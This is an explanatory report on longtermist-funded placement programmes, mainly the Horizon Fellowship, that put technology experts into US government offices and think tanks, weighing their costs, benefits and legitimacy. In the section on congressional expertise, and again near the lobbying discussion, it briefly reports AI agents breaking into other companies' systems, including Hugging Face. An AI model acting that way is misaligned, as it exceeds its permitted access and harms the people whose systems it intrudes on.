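# Placing people concerned with catastrophic risk in government and think tanks

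## What are these placement programmes, and where did they come from?

A placement programme selects people, usually trains them, and helps them get a post in a government office or a think tank (an institute that does policy research). It often pays their salary too. Washington has had such programmes for decades. Since about 2019, donors and organisations influenced by longtermism, a view about the moral importance of the long-run future, have paid for new ones. Most of these are for people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) or on biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

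Supporters see the programmes as a way to bring technical knowledge into governments that are short of it. Critics object that a few wealthy donors are helping to staff the offices that will regulate a technology the donors have strong views about. Both descriptions can be accurate, which is part of why the subject is contentious.

### The ideas behind them

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, there could be a great many of them, and what we do today can change how their lives go. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while humanity has over 200,000 years to go if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth could stay habitable for a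 billion. They defend a more demanding thesis, strong longtermism. Elliott Thornley, in a précis of their paper titled *Summary*, explains it as the claim that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. One version of the thesis is about the value of actions, and another is about what we ought to do. A person can hold the weaker view without the stronger, believing that future generations deserve far more attention than they get but not that they outweigh everything else.

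The weakest part of the longtermist argument is the claim that anyone can predictably affect the distant future. The effects of most of what people do today will have faded in a thousand years, but extinction would be permanent. A longtermist can therefore reason that even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. If the future might hold a trillion lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, though it is hard to know whether a particular grant or law really lowers the chance by that much. Extinction is an extreme case of catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a disaster on a global scale, such as an engineered pandemic. Existential risks are those that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who aren't longtermists also have reason to worry about catastrophes, since a pandemic that killed a tenth of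 the people now alive would be worth trying to prevent for their sake alone.

Effective altruism is the movement that brought these ideas money and recruits. MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, defines it as the project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people involved in setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name on 3 December 2011. Effective altruists first asked which charity did the most good per dollar, and many still work on malaria or the treatment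 of farm animals. Others began counting benefits to future people as well, which led many of them to work on AI and pandemics.

Getting from longtermism to AI takes empirical premises as well as moral ones, and 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice charity, sets them out. Its staff think that AI systems able to do most economically valuable cognitive work will probably exist by 2040 and could come much sooner. They think these systems could help people stage coups or design extremely powerful weapons, or could pursue goals of their own, and that the worst outcomes include extinction. They estimate that only a few thousand people work on the problem, and the laws and institutions around AI are still forming, so newcomers have a chance to shape them. They also include biosecurity, because AI makes biological threats worse. These forecasts may lead someone to want an AI programme for the sake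 of people already alive, and even a committed longtermist who rejects them could see no case for one.

Open Philanthropy, which funded most of the programmes described below, said it wanted to help people try out policy work because US government policy would shape how AI and biotechnology developed and what effects they had.

### The main funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The older name is correct for anything it did before then, which includes most of the history below.

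When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to advise many more donors. It directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz remain its core donors, and have given away over $4 billion with its help. Much of that went to causes unrelated to AI or the far future, including malaria vaccine trials, campaigns against lead poisoning and efforts to get more housing built.

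Its case for working on AI and biotechnology has also changed in tone. In 2021 Open Philanthropy referred openly to its "longtermism-motivated work". The 2025 announcement relies more on the economic argument that markets spend too little on safety, because companies collect the rewards of new technology quickly while the risks are distant and fall on other people. Accepting this argument does not require any view about people in the far future.

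### Four kinds of programme

People who write about this subject often run together programmes that do quite different things.

Through the Horizon Fellowship, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, pays people who know about AI, biotechnology or other emerging technologies to work full time in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank for up to two years. The host office supervises and directs each fellow's work. Past fellows have gone to the Department of Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

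A research fellowship at a policy institute resembles a short academic residency. GovAI, which started at Yale University in 2016 and is now an independent think tank, runs several in Washington. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lasts three months and provides a $21,000 stipend, a supervisor and a desk in GovAI's office. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a research question, which may lead to a report, a journal article or an op-ed. They do not join a government office, although GovAI may arrange part-time terms for someone who already works in one. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a group from varied professions, some of whom had moved into subjects entirely new to them. The fellowships are meant to start or speed up a career in AI policy, and GovAI reports that former fellows have gone on to government, think tanks and AI companies.

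The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, mostly takes people who already hold relevant jobs. It is a part-time programme with three workshops of several days each over a year, and other chances to meet senior people in the field. The centre's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) lists the 25 people chosen for 2026 from more than 270 applicants. Going by their listed employers, nine worked for a national government or the European Commission, including staff of the US State Department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the British Home Office and Cabinet Office. Open Philanthropy pays for the fellows' training and the contacts they make, while their employers appoint them to their posts.

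Career advice is the loosest of the four. 80,000 Hours has offered free advice since 2011 and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. It publishes guides and a job board, talks to people one to one, and suggests candidates to employers. By early 2026, it had advised over 7,500 people individually, and over 3,000 had reported changing their career plans significantly because of it. The second figure relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them and covers careers of every kind, so it doesn't show how many entered government.

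Of these, only the salaried placement puts someone to work in a public office while a private organisation pays them. Most of the legal and ethical argument is about that arrangement, and so mostly about Horizon.

### How they began

Placement programmes existed before longtermists adopted them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and other professional bodies do much the same. The American Political Science Association's *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists fellows at the Senate Finance Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others. Fellows can influence legislation. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* credits two of the society's fellows with work on the ADVANCE Act, an energy law that Congress passed in 2024, and one of them stayed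 in policy afterwards.

The Johns Hopkins programme also predates its longtermist funding. The centre, then part of the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, founded it in 2012 with support from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a branch of the US Defense Department (UPMC Center for Health Security, 2016). Open Philanthropy began funding it in October 2016 with a three-year grant, which the centre said it would use to expand the programme and build its alumni network.

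Large grants to think tanks came next. In 2019 a new institute at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was hiring staff, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI, was one of the people hiring. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot described meeting applicants who knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. They were risky to hire, and it was often easier to take on a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. There were few programmes where Zwetsloot could send the technical applicants to learn policy.

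Open Philanthropy agreed to try a programme for such people and announced it in 2021, with Zwetsloot running the project. In *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, it cited AAAS and TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, as partial models. Someone later asked in an online question session, *AMA* ("ask me anything"), how the new fellowship differed from those two. Open Philanthropy's team expected fellows' experience to be very similar, apart from the option of going to a think tank. The team said selection would differ because it was particularly keen on people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity.

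Open Philanthropy reported at the time that the 15 members of the first class took up posts in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in the summer of 2022. It recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for that year's fellowship, an average of about $191,000 per fellow.

Horizon grew out of this trial. Zwetsloot, who co-founded it in 2022, told the Chronicle that the plan had always been to launch a separate organisation with several funders. Open Philanthropy provided launch grants and later closed its own scheme. The scheme's old web page, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, now links to Coefficient Giving's career grants. By late 2023 Horizon also had money from the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and had spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence.

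### Whom the label describes

Journalists and politicians often call this whole network "longtermist" or "effective altruist". Those labels are fair for the funders and many of the founders, who have used them to describe themselves. 80,000 Hours lists longtermism among its foundational assumptions and considers itself part of the effective altruism world. The labels are much less likely to be accurate for the programmes' participants.

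The evidence for this is strongest for the 2022 fellows. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would look for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests and priorities. The application form, which *Technology policy fellowship* reproduces, asked how their plans fitted the organisation's goals. This is a real filter, but a virologist who wants better pandemic defences could honestly pass it without ever having thought about the distant future.

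The inference is weaker for later programmes. In its 2027 call, Horizon asks for expertise in a technology and an interest in public service, and the call reached students through a state university's careers page. Zwetsloot says that Horizon takes no policy positions and imparts none to its fellows. That is the founder's own account, and a programme can favour one outlook through where it advertises and whom its staff find impressive, even if the application form doesn't mention it. But suspicion of the selection process is not evidence of any particular fellow's views. The inference is weaker still for the biosecurity programme, because a Home Office official can attend three workshops that Open Philanthropy paid for without holding any particular view on moral philosophy.

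A wrong label can also do harm. Nolan and Forlini describe how, in September 2026, Trump administration officials turned "effective altruism" into an insult, with the Department of War posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A civil servant under that administration could plausibly lose their job over the label.

Funders can have influence even if the people they fund don't share their views. A donor who pays for twenty people to work on AI and none to work on housing changes what government offices can attend to. In this report, "longtermist-aligned" describes a funder or organisation that has given longtermist reasons for its work. Applied to a programme, the term refers to the source of its money or the aims of its founders. It describes a person only if that person has claimed the view.

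## Why would longtermists invest in government careers?

The argument for paying to place people in government has three premises: governments will make decisions that raise or lower catastrophic risk, few officials understand the technologies involved, and nobody can predict when the decisions will come. If all three are true, it seems sensible to train people early and have them in government jobs before anyone needs them.

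Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept every step of this argument. Longtermists also count everyone who might live later, which raises the stakes and makes them more willing to pay for a small chance of success. A grant can therefore look excellent to them even if it will most likely achieve nothing.

### Why government?

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes the federal government as probably the world's most consequential regulator of AI, because it has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours also thinks good ideas are often less scarce than people who can carry them out by drafting language that holds up and getting several agencies to agree on it.

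Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, gives the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991 as an example of how much policy can achieve (*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, 2020). As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for the task force, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a bill that Carter helped to draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

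The story makes a good case for philanthropists taking an interest in policy, but a weaker one for placement, because Carter came from outside with a report and an introduction. Still, the senators' own staff also mattered. According to Carter's later account, which Muehlhauser cites, Nunn, Lugar and three of their aides were already working on a similar scheme.

Even a junior official can influence policy, because elected politicians are generalists who rely on people who know the detail. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), a researcher who blogs about AI safety, says that congressional staffers sometimes draft bills or amendments themselves.

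An older guide, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), estimates individual influence by dividing the discretionary federal budget by the number of senior officials, which it says gives $142 million a year each. (The $1.2 trillion budget it quotes would give $100 million.) 80,000 Hours admits that this method double-counts, since an official and the official's boss can't both control the same money. Its interviews are more informative. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could describe a time they had done a lot of good, though 80,000 Hours couldn't check the stories. They more often recalled stopping a harmful policy than starting a good one. If that is typical, much of what a successful fellow does will be hard to see, because few people keep a record of provisions that never became law.

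### How scarce is the expertise?

*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* (Irwin, 2026), an October article in the AI policy publication Transformer, provides the best recent evidence on Congress. Irwin reported that no House member appeared to employ anyone on their personal staff to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first and had advertised for an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran said that other offices have someone who handles AI issues as they arise, along with several other subjects. Members tend to get technical knowledge from committee staff, who brief them. The majority party hires most of these staff, so Congress can lose much of its expertise after an election.

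This is good evidence that the House has few specialists, but it doesn't show that the generalists are ignorant, and it doesn't cover the Senate or the agencies. Moran's record suggests that a keen member with a generalist staff can do useful work on AI. In June 2026, apparently without any such specialist, Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make the leading companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irwin judged that Moran's bill was the only one that would have forced the company to be open about the attack.

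Figures on technical graduates weakly support the staffing evidence. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), found that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia and therefore none to government. However, a doctorate is a crude proxy, since many policy jobs don't require one.

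Senior people in governments and AI companies told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to hire qualified staff, and speakers at every national security and technology conference it attended lamented the government's lack of AI expertise. These complaints fit what Irwin found, although people who want more colleagues or bigger budgets tend to make them.

80,000 Hours also thinks that too few people in government are considering catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Congress could hire plenty of engineers who find those risks far-fetched, which would only partly satisfy a longtermist donor. Yet 80,000 Hours admits that it doesn't know how much concern about the long term would improve on the decisions a talented official would make anyway. This is an important uncertainty because the first fellowship selected partly for such concern.

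80,000 Hours guessed that at least 20 senior offices would need someone who understands advanced AI, and that about one entrant in ten would rise that far, which implies 200 entrants. Placing them all would cost about $38 million, at roughly $191,000 each, the average for Open Philanthropy's 2022 class. That is less than 1% of what Tuna and Moskovitz have given away with Open Philanthropy's help. The idea appeals to a large donor because it is cheap if it works at all, though the number of offices and the share of entrants who reach them are both guesses.

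### Why pay for people before choosing a policy?

Open Philanthropy mostly didn't think it knew which laws to campaign for to make AI safer. In 2020, Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter American and European regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", because it is unclear whether the effect is positive or negative.

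Even a moderate risk of harm makes a grant's expected benefits more expensive. Muehlhauser describes a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. On average it yields 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 40% is really a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the average drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each.

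Berger and Oehlsen (2025) explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this uncertainty led Open Philanthropy to put its early money into academic research, new institutions and training people. They still see a severe shortage of talent, and their remedies include fellowships that help place people in government offices.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, gives a fuller version of the reasoning in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe predicts that any plan for an international agreement to control AI is almost certain to fail if it is written many years ahead. Dafoe compares this to 1945 and 1946, when governments tried to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others to think ahead. But the negotiations depended on things Wells could not have foreseen,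 such as Soviet espionage, the rules of the new United Nations and the temperaments of a few officials.

Dafoe concludes that the useful preparation is to have adaptable experts whom powerful people already trust. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its findings, including the competence, reputation and contacts that researchers gain.

This argument has a gap. Training people leaves open the question of which policies are good and leaves the decision to someone else later. That helps only if that person will know more by then and will use the knowledge well.

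The case for starting early is easier to accept, because someone who begins to learn the subject when a crisis starts will usually be too late. 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape* (2025) points out that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that COVID-19 turned long-serving biosecurity specialists into advisers on major decisions almost overnight. But a crisis gives an advantage to whoever has a proposal ready, even if the proposal is unwise, and the PATRIOT Act vastly expanded government surveillance.

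Unpredictable timing is also a reason to avoid slow careers. The guide suggests that people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years work on AI sooner, perhaps as congressional staffers, a job that often requires only a bachelor's degree. In November 2026, ethanelasky listed seven AI bills and drafts and thought that Congress might pass a bipartisan safety law in its next session, which would be too soon for a fellow who reaches a senior post in the 2030s to help with it.

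### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that one placement costs $200,000, which is close to the 2022 average. The next four numbers are invented:

- The fellow has a 40% chance of staying in government.
- A fellow who stays has a 5% chance of holding a relevant post when an important decision comes.
- Having this person in the post lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 5 in a million.
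- The catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of those now alive.

Multiplying these figures (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.000005 × 800,000,000) gives 80 lives saved on average, or $2,500 a life. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives, or $4,000 a life. At that rate, the same $200,000 would save 50 people, 30 fewer than the placement.

The least certain inputs are the chance that the person holds the right post and the difference they make there. This table shows the expected number of lives saved if each input is multiplied or divided by ten.

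| Chance of holding a relevant post | Risk falls by 0.5 in a million | Risk falls by 5 in a million | Risk falls by 50 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 5% | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 50% | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |

A placement has to save more than 50 lives to beat bednets. If either input is a tenth of the first guess, the placement saves 8 lives at $25,000 each, and bednets are clearly the better buy. If both inputs are a tenth of the first guess, it saves fewer than one. The highest and lowest estimates in the table differ by a factor of ten thousand. A 50% chance of being in the right post is surely too optimistic, but few of the other values in the table are easy to rule out.

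The figures in the table are much higher for a longtermist, who also counts the lives of future people. If the catastrophe is human extinction, and 100 trillion people would otherwise live, which is the most cautious of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, then even the least favourable case in the table is worth 100,000 lives, or 2,000 times what the bednets would achieve. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) makes a similar calculation. If £1 billion of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by just 0.001%, then £10,000 would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the same sum given to the best health charities would save about four. The paper names two organisations that do suitable work, one of which is CSET, the Georgetown think tank. But the 0.001% is an assumption, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative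 evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is.

Almost any positive number would pass this test, so it isn't much help in choosing between programmes. The result depends almost entirely on whether the number is positive, which brings back the uncertainty that troubled Muehlhauser.

Philosophers who work on longtermism have also questioned how far it extends. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that it may hold for fewer decisions than many supporters think. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, well short of the expansive form that attracts many longtermists. The distinction matters here because funding the first few fellows could be well worth the money even if funding the two-hundredth is not.

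### What could shrink the benefit, or reverse it?

The host office might have found someone just as good. Washington already had plenty of similar fellowships, and *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* listed five of them. If an equally able person would have filled the post nine times out of ten, the example's estimate falls from 80 lives to 8.

Supporters can reply that a fellow whose salary is paid from outside is often an additional staff member, so the fellow doesn't take anyone's job. They can also point to what fellows do after the first placement. Open Philanthropy's team wrote in *AMA* that much of the value comes from moving fellows into careers that include some time in government. Later careers are a better measure of success, but they raise the same difficulty over a longer period, because people who apply for policy fellowships might have reached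 government by another route. A fair estimate would compare fellows with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Officials also have to carry out other people's priorities. White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them, and 80,000 Hours warns its readers that most of their colleagues in government won't prioritize AI safety. Someone who joined to work on pandemics could spend much of the year on broadband. Supporters reply that politicians take many of their priorities from the specialists around them. Both points have some truth, but supporters can't rely too heavily on theirs, because it raises a question of legitimacy as well as effectiveness. The more a fellow can steer an office, the more reason the public has to ask who chose the fellow.

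Early advice may prove wrong. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegal fentanyl had become the larger danger. 80,000 Hours uses this example to show that AI policy needs thoughtful people, but thoughtful people could make the same mistake. A real expert on the opioid problem as it stood in 2016 could have given confident advice that soon went out of date. Bad advice is also much harder to reverse once it becomes law than when it appears only in a think-tank report.

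In the worked example, a fellow who helps 55% of the time and does an equal amount of harm the other 45% has a tenth of the expected value of one who always helps. If help and harm are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, no matter how many future people are at stake.

The usual defence is that people, unlike statutes, can change their minds. That is less reassuring if they all trained in one programme and share its blind spots. Open Philanthropy responds that it deliberately funds people who disagree. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers from groups it had supported. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. However, it is easier to verify that funded researchers disagree than that officials placed in government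 do, because researchers publish their findings.

Placing people in government could also provoke a backlash. 80,000 Hours warns that people who go into government to work on AI safety could tie the subject to one ideological camp and make it easier to dismiss. The attacks on effective altruism in 2026 made this risk less hypothetical. A per-person estimate captures the risk poorly, because one fellow's scandal can end access for all the others and a bigger network is a more visible target. The harm may therefore grow with each recruit, even as each one adds less benefit.

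### Lobbying and research as alternatives

Lobbying is quicker than placement and can be much cheaper. ethanelasky estimates that reading the AI bills, deciding what to ask for and meeting a staffer takes several hours. He or she also reports that staffers want to learn about AI but don't know whom to trust. At ten hours per meeting, including preparation, and $100 an hour for an expert's time (both rough guesses), one $200,000 placement costs as much as 200 meetings.

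The details of a bill can be worth that effort. ethanelasky reports hearing that some draft language for a system of government-licensed AI evaluators would have admitted only for-profit organisations, excluding nonprofits such as METR, which tests advanced models. The conversations were confidential, so nobody else can check this account, but a well-informed visitor could get such a clause removed in an afternoon.

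But a visitor has to compete with many others. Stanford HAI also found that industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI had nearly tripled to 37% by 2025, making companies the largest group, while academia's share had fallen to 15%. A fellow is still in the office after the visitors leave and can help the member judge what they said. Lobbying also requires a donor to know what to ask for. If the donor already knows, for example, that a clause is badly drafted, paying for a year-long placement seems like a roundabout way to get it changed.

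Research has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to placement. Anyone can use a good paper, and a mistaken one is fairly easy to correct, but somebody in government has to take it up for it to affect policy. Nunn–Lugar needed both Carter's report and senators and aides who were ready to act on it. This suggests that usable research and people in government who will read it each make the other more valuable. A donor who funds only one may get little from it.

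The comparison with industry is less favorable to placement in government. In the 2023 revision of its older guide, 80,000 Hours generally recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. It reasoned that the companies would probably matter more to AI's development in the near term and had fewer senior people, and that moving from them into government later would be fairly easy. Someone who followed that advice and later joined the government would bring more technical knowledge, but also closer ties to the firms the government might regulate.

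Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley also mention the option of saving the money in a fund until a better opportunity comes. They suggest that the period before advanced AI comes into wide use would be a good time to spend it. In 2021 a donor could still have expected to wait for that period. Waiting is much harder to justify now that AI agents are breaking into other companies' systems and Congress is considering several safety bills.

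## How does the Horizon Fellowship choose, train and place people?

Placement can do what its funders hope only if a programme finds able people who would not have reached government anyway, and gets them into offices that can use them. Horizon's process takes most of a year. This section follows it using the example of an engineer who has built machine-learning systems for five years and has never worked in policy, because Zwetsloot started the fellowship with such people in mind.

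### Getting in

Applications for the 2027 class closed on 30 August 2026. The engineer would have answered written questions, taken a short paid work test, sat interviews and supplied references. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November, according to the call for applications that Binghamton University republished. Applicants need expertise in a technology, but Horizon accepts coursework, policy writing or serious self-study as evidence of it. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, an advertisement for the 2025 class, limited applications to US citizens, permanent residents and some foreign students at American universities. Think tank placements are the easiest for non-citizens to get, because many government posts require a security clearance.

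When Open Philanthropy still ran the scheme, its staff cared more about personality than knowledge. Open Philanthropy (2022) told applicants that it could teach people how congressional committees work, but that communication skills were harder to change. It also said that "technology expertise" is a looser concept in Washington than in San Francisco, so someone from a health technology company could usually claim relevant experience. This weakens the claim that fellows bring deep technical knowledge. Some do, such as a data scientist who went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs export controls, but others may be experts mainly by comparison with the generalists around them.

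The engineer, with five years' experience, would enter as a fellow for a first term of 12 months. Junior fellows usually have less than three years' experience and no doctorate. They can work only at think tanks, and their first term is six months. For 2027, Horizon has added senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience and may lead projects or advise senior officials.

### Three tracks and ten weeks of training

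Each applicant chooses one track: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Coefficient Giving's page for the 2023 class describes the work on each. In a federal agency, fellows analyse technical questions, edit policy documents, brief senior officials and help agencies coordinate. In Congress, they work for one member or for a committee. They may prepare hearings, draft legislation and explain technology to other staff, and they need to be happy covering a fairly broad range of subjects. Think-tank fellows write reports and brief policymakers, while junior ones help with other people's research and organise events. If the engineer wants to spend the whole year on AI, an agency or a think tank is probably a safer choice than a member's personal office.

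Training for the 2027 class runs from January to March. It is remote and part-time, so the engineer can keep their job, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. In 2023 the training took seven to ten hours a week. Fellows learn how the federal government operates and how to write a policy memo. According to Opportunity Desk, the 2026 training also covered "AI and biosecurity policy debates". By choosing which debates to cover and which speakers to invite, a programme could shape its fellows' views without taking a position on a bill.

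The congressional track used to work differently. Its 2023 fellows moved to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organisation on full pay, then had three weeks to find an office. Horizon now describes a single process for every track, though it still cooperates with older programmes. Photographs from TechCongress show fellows from both programmes touring Capitol Hill together during orientation in 2026.

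### Finding an office

In April and May the engineer looks for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and coaches them for interviews. Each office then decides whether to take the fellow. According to Horizon, most fellows receive several offers.

Under the 2023 rules, trainees in the executive and think-tank tracks had two months to find a host, and anyone who failed left the programme. Trainees became "fellows" only once a host had accepted them, so any placement rate should count everyone who completed the training. All 15 finalists in the first class found posts. In January 2026 Horizon still reported a placement rate of 100%, but in its July call it reported "nearly 100%", so perhaps someone has since failed to find a placement.

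Even a perfect rate is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because the host gets a full-time worker without paying a salary, and many offices would take a merely adequate candidate on those terms. Hosts still have some reason to be choosy, since a fellow takes up a desk and a supervisor's time, and some posts require a clearance. A host gives better evidence of demand if it later hires the fellow with its own money, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with one AI fellow.

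Zwetsloot says that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. It may not need to, because an engineer who cares about chip exports can apply to the Commerce Department without being told to, and will find it easier to get an interview where Horizon's staff know the hiring manager.

### Pay, supervision and what comes next

Once the placement starts, Horizon pays the fellow's salary and the host directs the work. Federal rules allow Horizon to pay under certain conditions. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the senator's Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides. Horizon also provides mentoring and career advice during the placement.

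Pay has risen, particularly for 2027. The figures for 2026 come from Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*.

| Class | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow | Extra for health care or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | – | $15,000 |
| 2026 | $75,000 | $113,000 | – | $15,000 |
| 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |

In 2023 Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon tried not to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The 15% pay rise for ordinary fellows between 2026 and 2027 makes the programme more realistic for an engineer with a mortgage, but it also makes it harder to avoid attracting people who would refuse a government salary.

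Fellows can apply for a second term, for a total of up to two years, and may change hosts, for example by spending one year at a think tank and the next in Congress. In 2023, the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all had to agree to an extension. A funder with that power can affect how long someone stays in an office, even if it never comments on their work. After the fellowship, Horizon helps fellows find permanent jobs.

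### Senior recruits and wider support

In July 2026 Horizon was also recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, whose terms appear in Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. The fellowship places people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who have held a security clearance. Fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows earn at least $250,000, which is well above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

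Horizon began by training newcomers, a few of whom might reach important posts years later. It now also pays experienced people to take such posts directly, which makes sense if the major decisions about AI will be made soon. This also connects private funding more directly to important public decisions.

Horizon helps many more people without placing them. Its Career Accelerator, which began in 2025, is a remote, part-time programme of mentoring, training and grants of up to $100,000. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) suggests it for final-year students, professors and mid-career professionals, and the fellowship for anyone who mainly wants a long placement. Horizon also runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Harvard University's *Horizon Institute for Public Service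 and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026) says many participants went on to other programmes at either organisation, including the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

### How many people has Horizon placed?

The best single source is a January 2026 job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. In it, Horizon counted more than 80 fellows in full-time placements since 2022, a period that includes the class Open Philanthropy paid for. It was training another 35 for 2026, its largest class yet. Horizon also claimed to have helped "100+" experts into important roles through the fellowship, but that figure probably includes the 35 who had not yet started.

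Other totals count different groups. By then the accelerator had served more than 60 participants, and Horizon had supported over 1,000 individuals through events, advice and headhunting. It credits that support with "many dozens" of job changes. The 1,000 could include a student who attended one workshop. Adding the totals together could count some people twice, such as someone who attended a workshop and then became a fellow.

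Many of the 80 went to think tanks and never worked in government as fellows. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If the count covers every class, fewer than one fellow in five had gone to Congress, though it isn't clear how the newspaper counted fellows who worked for committees.

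The split is good evidence that Horizon doesn't work for one party. Its advisers and directors are further evidence. Jason Matheny, who worked in the Biden White House, once sat on its advisory board, and Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser, as a board member. But the split doesn't show much about whether the fellows share a view of AI, because people in both parties support tight controls on chip exports.

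Retention figures also need careful reading. In its call for the 2026 class, reproduced in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon reported that 100% of alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy and public service "or to graduate programs". A year later it said that over 90% had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Both can be true if some alumni became students. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation written when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, gives a 100% rate of staying in policy and public service and doesn't mention graduate school.

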